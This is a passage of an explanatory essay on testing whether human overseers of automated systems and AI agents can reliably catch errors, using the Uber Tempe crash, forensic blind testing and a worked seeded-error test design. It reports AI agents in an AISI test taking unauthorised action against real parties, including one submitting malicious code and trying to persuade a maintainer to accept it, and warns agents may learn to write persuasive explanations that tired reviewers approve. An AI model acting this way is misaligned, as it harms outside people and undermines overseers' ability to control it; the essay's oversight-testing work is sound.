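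The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. It identified the emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to prevent needless hard braking, so the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In practice, avoiding the crash depended on the operator in the driver's seat, and the NTSB found that her mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Tempe police calculated from the in-car video that she had looked down for almost seven of the 22 minutes before the crash.

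Her role had recently changed. Until late 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to follow the system's messages and label events for later analysis. It then removed the second person. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also deal with a screen in the centre of the dashboard, so her job sometimes required her to look down. The second person would also have been the most likely to notice that she had stopped watching the road.

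A camera in Uber's car filmed the operator, and supervisors could review the video afterwards, but the NTSB found that they rarely did. Nothing in the car warned operators when they looked away from the road. After the crash, Uber went back to having two people in each car and added a system that checks attention in real time.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. The role was therefore feasible, and an alert driver would have passed a short demonstration. To find out whether operators could perform it reliably, Uber could have had ordinary operators work full shifts alone on a closed course, with the same screen duties and their phones within reach. It could have filmed their eyes and occasionally moved a dummy into the road without any alert. Running the same shifts with two-person crews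 would have shown what the second person contributed.

A few hours of video, chosen at random from normal shifts, could also have shown how much time operators spent looking down, without a staged hazard or new equipment.

### An agent's proposal and a stranger's refusal

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a test in which AISI ran agents on a security challenge 122 times and deliberately gave them access to the open internet. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

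The most serious action in AISI's test came from an agent that proposed malicious code to a public software project and tried to persuade its maintainer to accept it. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, the maintainer rejected the code and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the maintainer worked outside AISI and had no oversight role in the test. Noqta, a technology site, quotes AISI as writing that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

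AISI's staff learned of the problem when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI reports that the team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and contained the incident about an hour after discovery. That hour excludes the time between the agent's first unauthorised action and the alert, so an organisation that times its response only from discovery will underestimate how long an incident lasts.

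Several laboratories had similar incidents in 2026, for different technical reasons. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It also tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Limiting internet access matters most if the people watching the monitors prove as fallible as other overseers.

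### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, and that affects how they judge the people involved. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in a set of real cases. They also wrote versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who rated the same care as appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent.

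Hindsight can also make an overseer's failure look simpler than it was. Anyone who reads about the Tempe crash knows when the operator needed to be watching the road, but for more than 20 minutes before then, looking down had had no consequences. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB blamed her inattention, but also Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators, which a developer can correct before deployment more easily than an operator's inattention.

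Accident reports also lack a comparison with ordinary days. Suppose investigators find that the overseer was holding a phone in eight of ten accidents. If overseers also hold phones on 80% of uneventful shifts, that finding doesn't suggest that phones caused the accidents. Investigators can't calculate a detection rate from accidents either, because accidents leave out every error that an overseer caught. The opposite mistake is to count only the catches, as AISI would have done if it had treated the maintainer's refusal as proof that human review works.

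An employer can reduce both problems by keeping recordings of randomly chosen ordinary sessions, along with near misses and successful interventions. To limit hindsight bias, it can show reviewers a mix of these recordings, stop each one just before the outcome, and ask whether the overseer could catch an error if one came next.

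## Designing a pre-deployment test for an AI oversight role

Suppose a company wants an engineer to approve commands from three AI agents. Each agent sends 12 requests an hour, so she would answer 36 an hour and 288 in an eight-hour shift. About one request in 1,000 would do serious damage. The company can combine the methods described so far into one test of this role:

1. Write the role down as events, deadlines and actions.
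2. Calculate whether one person could meet the deadlines at all.
3. Fix the acceptance criteria.
4. Rehearse full shifts with the intended staff and their real tools.
5. Seed errors of the kinds that matter, and measure detection, false alarms, lateness and workload.
6. Compare the results with the criteria.

Doing the calculation first saves money, because a role that fails it doesn't need a rehearsal. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose seeding flaws in the same way to test the people who review AI agents inside AI companies. They found no published test of those reviewers. US clinical laboratories are already tested this way, and face sanctions if they don't process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

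### Events, deadlines and actions

| Event | Deadline | What the engineer must do | If she doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent asks to run a command | 5 minutes | Approve or refuse it | The request expires and nothing runs |
| The log shows customer records going to a public server | 90 seconds | Halt the agent | The copying continues |
| An agent gives up halfway through a database move | 1 hour | Work out what has changed, then finish or undo the move | Customers return to the old database |

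The second row fails the calculation because the halt control takes 35 seconds to work, which leaves even the company's most experienced engineer no time to spare. Nothing protects the records if she is too slow. The company should automatically block transfers to unknown servers and remove this duty from the role.

The row for approving commands passes. At 45 seconds each, requests take up 45% of her time, and by the queue formula she would answer 2.6% of them late. But the duties in different rows affect one another. If she spends 20 minutes on a failed database move, 12 requests arrive in the meantime, and most expire. Another 18 arrive during a half-hour lunch break. Either a colleague has to cover the queue at these times or the agents have to pause, and the rehearsal should include whichever arrangement the company chooses.

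### Criteria fixed beforehand

The company should set the required detection rate according to how much harm it can accept. Over 250 shifts a year, the engineer would receive about 72 damaging commands. If she caught 80%, she would miss about 14. At 95% she would miss between three and four, and at 99% fewer than one. Suppose the company keeps recoverable copies of its databases and decides it can accept three or four misses a year.

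| Measure | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Damaging commands refused before the deadline | At least 95%, shown with 95% confidence |
| Sound commands refused | No more than 3% |
| Answers later than five minutes | No more than 5% |
| Safe state reached when nobody responds | Every time |

The test limits false alarms because an engineer who refused everything would catch every error. The company also measures workload to help explain the other results, but doesn't use it as a criterion.

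### The rehearsal

Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The company can avoid this by having its engineers do the actual job for a few weeks while its existing safeguard stays in place, such as a colleague who checks every command before it runs. The engineers do useful work during the test, and a real error that one of them misses does no harm. They shouldn't know which commands the colleague stops, since that would give them feedback they won't have later.

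Twelve of the people who would hold the role take part, from the newest to the most experienced, and none of them helped design it. They work day and night shifts with their usual breaks, messages and interruptions.

The seeded errors should come from the company's own incidents and near misses, and from mistakes the agents made in earlier tests. They should include omissions, such as a database move that skips the backup. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information he had deleted. He didn't test people, but a human reviewer also has nothing to notice when information is missing.

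Before using an error in the test, the company should check that an engineer can find it from what is on the reviewer's screen when she knows something is wrong and has unlimited time. If she can't, the company needs to change the screen, because paying closer attention wouldn't help a reviewer find the error.

The test has to time the response until the danger is over. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run then took two and a half hours. A company that measured only the time until the review began would have recorded 18 minutes.

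The engineers can also rate how thoroughly they checked a few of their decisions. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught a hidden defect, but that their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, out of five, on the one they caught. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so the company can't use them to rank its staff.

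### Fifty-nine errors and no misses

Suppose the engineers catch exactly 95% of damaging commands, and each result is independent of the others. The chance that they catch all of *n* seeded errors is 0.95ⁿ. The company wants a role that is no better than this to pass at most 5% of the time, so

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 = 58.4

It needs 59 errors with no misses. To allow one miss, it adds the chance of missing exactly one:

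0.95ⁿ + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 93. Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic for safety calculations. The German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to the field in the early 1990s, according to *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019). Raising the 95% to 99% increases the required sample from 59 to 299.

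The small sample is hard on good roles:

| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Chance of passing if the engineers really catch 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

With 59 errors, the company would reject an excellent role nearly half the time. It must also choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 59 errors, sees one miss and then continues to 93, the chance of approving a role that catches only 95% of errors rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

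A pass applies only to the mixture of errors in the test. Suppose skipped backups make up 4% of the errors, and the engineers miss every one but catch everything else. The role still meets the criterion, because their overall detection rate is 96%. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates how easily a sample can miss a small danger. In its example, an imaginary device has 2,500 possible states, a few of them unsafe, and 45% of random samples of 90 states contained no unsafe state. If one kind of error would be far worse than the others, the test needs 59 errors of that kind.

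### Why one person can't supply all 59

The calculation assumes that results are independent, which isn't true when the same person is given several errors. Suppose one engineer in ten doesn't know that a certain command deletes backups and always approves it, while the other nine always refuse it. The detection rate across all engineers is 90%, so the role should fail. If 59 engineers each see the command once, the chance that none of them approves it is 0.2%. If six engineers see it about ten times each, the chance is 53%. If one engineer sees it 59 times, the chance is 90%, because the result depends only on which engineer was picked.

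People's behavior also changes during a test. For example, an engineer who has just caught a dangerous command may read the next few more carefully. Giving many people the same error is also a problem, because an easy one will inflate everybody's score.

Statisticians make a rough correction for this:

effective number of errors = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of errors each person sees, and *r* is the correlation between two results from the same person, which the company must estimate from a pilot or from similar studies. Suppose each of the 12 engineers works eight shifts with an average of one seeded error per shift, which makes 96 errors in all. If *r* is 0.05, the 96 errors are equivalent to about 71 independent ones, which is enough for the rule that allows no misses but not for the rule that allows one. If *r* is 0.2, they are equivalent to only 40, and the company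 needs more engineers.

If only these 12 people would ever do the job, differences between them would matter less, because the company could test all of them. How well the results apply to future hires depends on how many people took part.

### Realistic error rates cost too much

At one fault in 1,000 requests, an engineer meets about 0.29 faults per shift:

| Faults seeded per shift | Share of requests that are faulty | Shifts needed for 59 faults |
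|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 205 |
| 1 | about 1 in 220 | 59 |
| 3 | about 1 in 90 | 20 |
| 29 | about 1 in 10 | 2 |

Waiting for natural faults takes even more work than the table shows. In 205 shifts the engineers would answer about 59,000 requests, and somebody would have to recheck them all to find the 59 faulty ones. Seeding one error per shift shortens the test to 59 shifts, but makes faults about four and a half times as common as they will be on the job.

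The best precedent is the hospital experiment in which radiologists missed far more cancers in normal work than in the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, describe their design as a compromise. They added the 100 test cases slowly, over nine months, so that the share of scans showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, which they considered too small a change to affect the result. Radiologists missed 15 of the cancers in normal work, but all six who later read the cases in the laboratory found seven of those 15, so a test at the laboratory's cancer rate would have counted those seven as easy.

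Seeding errors can improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters. When they added trials with known targets, detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. It rose even when participants got no feedback, apparently because targets seemed more common. The gain was clear only for the letter that appeared most often in the added trials. Students looking for letters are very different from engineers reading commands, but the result suggests that detection may drop if a company seeds errors during the test and stops once it has approved the role.

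The simplest remedy is to keep seeding errors at the same rate after approval. The engineers then go on working under the conditions in which they passed, and the company gets a continuous measure of their performance. It should also vary the number of errors at random, so that some shifts have none and others two or three. Otherwise the engineers will learn that they can relax once they have found the day's error. The company can also give some engineers fewer seeded errors, such as one every four shifts. The comparison will be rough, but if these engineers catch a much smaller share, the main result is too optimistic.

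Having the engineers do real work during the test keeps its cost down, because the main extra expenses are preparing the errors and paying for the second check. The 96 shifts take eight working days if all 12 engineers work at once.

### Keeping the test hidden

People may be more careful when they know they are being tested. Forensic laboratories have long faced this problem, because accredited ones must take regular proficiency tests that analysts can usually recognise. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 national study in which laboratories had more misses and more false alarms on disguised samples than on declared ones. *Blind testing in firearms* also warns that analysts may behave differently in declared tests.

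Hundl and colleagues describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center hides its tests. A quality division separate from the laboratory sections invents a suspect, a date of birth and an address, packs the sample in a standard police kit and submits it through the police property room. From 2015 to 2018 the division submitted 973 samples, and analysts identified 51 as tests.

Each command the company seeds should fit the agent's current task, match its usual style, and arrive at a plausible moment. Someone outside the engineers' team should prepare these commands, and only that person should be able to distinguish them from the agent's own in the records. Afterwards, the company can ask the engineers which commands they suspected were seeded and calculate the detection rate with and without those. If the two rates differ widely, the engineers were partly responding to the test.

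Disguise only partly solves the problem, because the engineers still know that a trial is under way. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch. A role that barely passes therefore deserves less trust than the confidence level implies.

### Treating staff fairly

Seeding errors deceives employees about their own work, so the company needs their agreement in advance. The radiologists in the hospital experiment gave written consent, and an ethics board approved the study. They knew the researchers would add cases but not which cases or when, and none of them reported recognising one. An employee may find it hard to refuse her employer, so anyone who declines should be able to do other work without having to explain why.

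A fictional command should not harm anyone, so the system has to discard it whether the engineer approves or refuses it. If she refuses it, the system should tell her it was fictional before she spends an hour investigating. The hospital used a similar safeguard, telling radiologists that a case was fictitious if they tried to enter a final abnormal report. After the test, the company should show each engineer her own results.

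The hardest question is what else the company may do with those results. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting known errors and responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. Airports already come close to using test data this way. Becker and colleagues note that US baggage screeners must take remedial training if their monthly scores on fictional threats fall below a standard.

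A test of the role should not be used to judge individuals, because each person faces too few errors for a reliable estimate of their detection rate. An engineer who catches four of five errors has an observed rate of 80%, but her true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Punishing her would be arbitrary, and would encourage her colleagues to refuse anything doubtful or to warn one another about the test. The company should promise in writing to use the results only to judge the role, and should leave names out of the report that managers see.

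### When the right answer is disputed

The same procedure works for an automated decision system, such as one that recommends whether to grant a benefit, but its errors are harder to define. Some are clear, such as misreading an income or applying last year's limit, and the company can seed these as it would a dangerous command. For cases that call for judgement, the company can ask several experienced caseworkers to decide independently, and calculate a detection rate only from the cases on which they agree. When they disagree, it can record whether the overseer notices that the case is doubtful and passes it on.

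Testing for unfairness between groups needs a different design. The company can prepare pairs of applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, give the two applications in each pair to different overseers, and compare the decisions across many pairs. It has to choose a definition of fairness before it starts.

Sometimes the policy behind the role makes success impossible to define. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives the example of a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use risk scores in sentencing, but only if the scores did not change their decisions. Judges could meet that condition only by making the scores useless. No test could show that they were overseeing such a system well, so the agency has to decide what the overseer is meant to achieve before it recruits anyone.

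### When to test again

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, or new tools or permissions for the agents | Collect the new system's errors, then run the full test |
| More requests, or requests that take longer to review | The calculation, then the rehearsal if the role still passes |
| Staff with different experience or training | The seeded errors, with the new people |
| A new screen, alarm or automated check | The rehearsal |
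| Training the agents on the engineers' approvals | The full test |

A fourth agent would bring 48 requests an hour, and 6.9% of answers would miss the deadline, according to the queue formula. That exceeds the 5% limit, so the company can reject the change without a rehearsal.

A new model can have the same effect even if the number of agents stays the same. In the clinical audit study, GPT-5.4 had to send people about a third more cases than Claude Sonnet 5, which was almost as accurate. An increase of a third would also raise 36 requests an hour to 48.

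The last row of the table addresses a concern raised by Mitchell and colleagues. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, an agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed explanations that tired reviewers accept. The engineers' detection rate could then fall while their approval rate rose.

Few companies will repeat a 96-shift test every time they update a model, but continuing to seed errors makes this less of a problem. When a company changes the model, it can restore the second check, watch the results as they come in, and remove the check only once the engineers have again caught enough errors of the kinds the new model makes.

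### When the role fails

Suppose the 12 engineers refuse 84 of the 96 seeded commands, reject 2% of sound ones and answer 3% late. They meet the criteria for false alarms and lateness but clearly fail on detection. Seven of the 12 misses are skipped backups, and most of the rest come in the last two hours of a shift. The company can respond in several ways, but it has to test any new arrangement with fresh errors.

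**Asking for fewer approvals.** Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the consequential decisions that only people may take, such as starting a large training run, and to test those people by planting flawed proposals. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend setting limits within which an agent may act alone, so that reviewers can save their attention for decisions that need it. If a filter sends the engineer only a tenth of the commands but 90% of the damaging ones, she reads 29 a shift and about one in 110 is damaging, which is nine times the rate without the filter.

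However, the engineer never sees the other 10% of damaging commands. Even if she catches 95% of those she receives, only about 86% are stopped overall, slightly less than the 87.5% she stopped before. She also loses track of what the agents are doing. The approach works only if the filter is very good, so the company has to test the filter as thoroughly as it tests the engineer.

Anthropic favours automating the check for most of the commands its coding agent runs. The best argument for this is the experiment in which its classifier blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands overall as people did. Improving software is also easier and faster than retraining engineers. After the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic misbehaviour, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

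A check built on AI can miss the same errors as the agent it is checking. The systems in Litvak's test differed enough that a combination found 93 errors while the best single system found 71, yet they all missed the same omissions, the kind of error the engineers also missed most. The classifier still needs a person as well, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. For the skipped backups, a fixed rule that blocks any database move without a recent backup would be safer than either a classifier or an engineer.

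Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight needs, and that developers have put far more effort into what agents can do than into what overseers need. On this view, the 12 misses are evidence of a badly designed job. The company could shorten shifts, rotate the engineers through work they do without AI, group related commands for review, and have each engineer write down her own judgement before she sees the agent's explanation. It could also drop targets that reward fast approval. Shorter shifts would be a good first change because the misses cluster late in the shift.

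Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. A stronger objection is that few of their measures have been shown to improve detection. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface to improve it, but the interface made people faster and more confident without making them meaningfully more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are not enough, so they also propose changes to working conditions. The evidence for those changes is thin too, so the company should treat each one as a hypothesis for the next test.

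Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that none required testing how people work with the algorithm before adopting it. He argues that agencies should assume oversight doesn't work, and refuse to deploy the algorithm, until experiments with laypeople and then practitioners show that it does. The public or its representatives should also approve the results. He doubts that training and design can fully fix oversight, because organisations tend to adopt an algorithm where it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

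His most persuasive argument is that an overseer who can't do her job still protects the people who chose the system, because they can blame her when it fails. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Refusing to deploy a tool also has drawbacks. The caseworkers who advised people on food assistance were more accurate on average with chatbots than without them, even when the chatbots were poor, so an agency that waited for proof of good oversight might withhold a tool that already helps its clients. Langer and colleagues say that empirical tests require money and specialists, which small companies may lack. Green's proposal partly addresses these problems because it applies only above a certain level of risk and its test is whether people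 decide better with the algorithm than without it, which the chatbots might well have passed.

That allowance doesn't help the company with the three agents, because the company justified the role by the damage the engineer would prevent, and she let through one damaging command in eight. Until a new arrangement passes the test, the company can keep the second check in place or let the agents work only on copies of the data.
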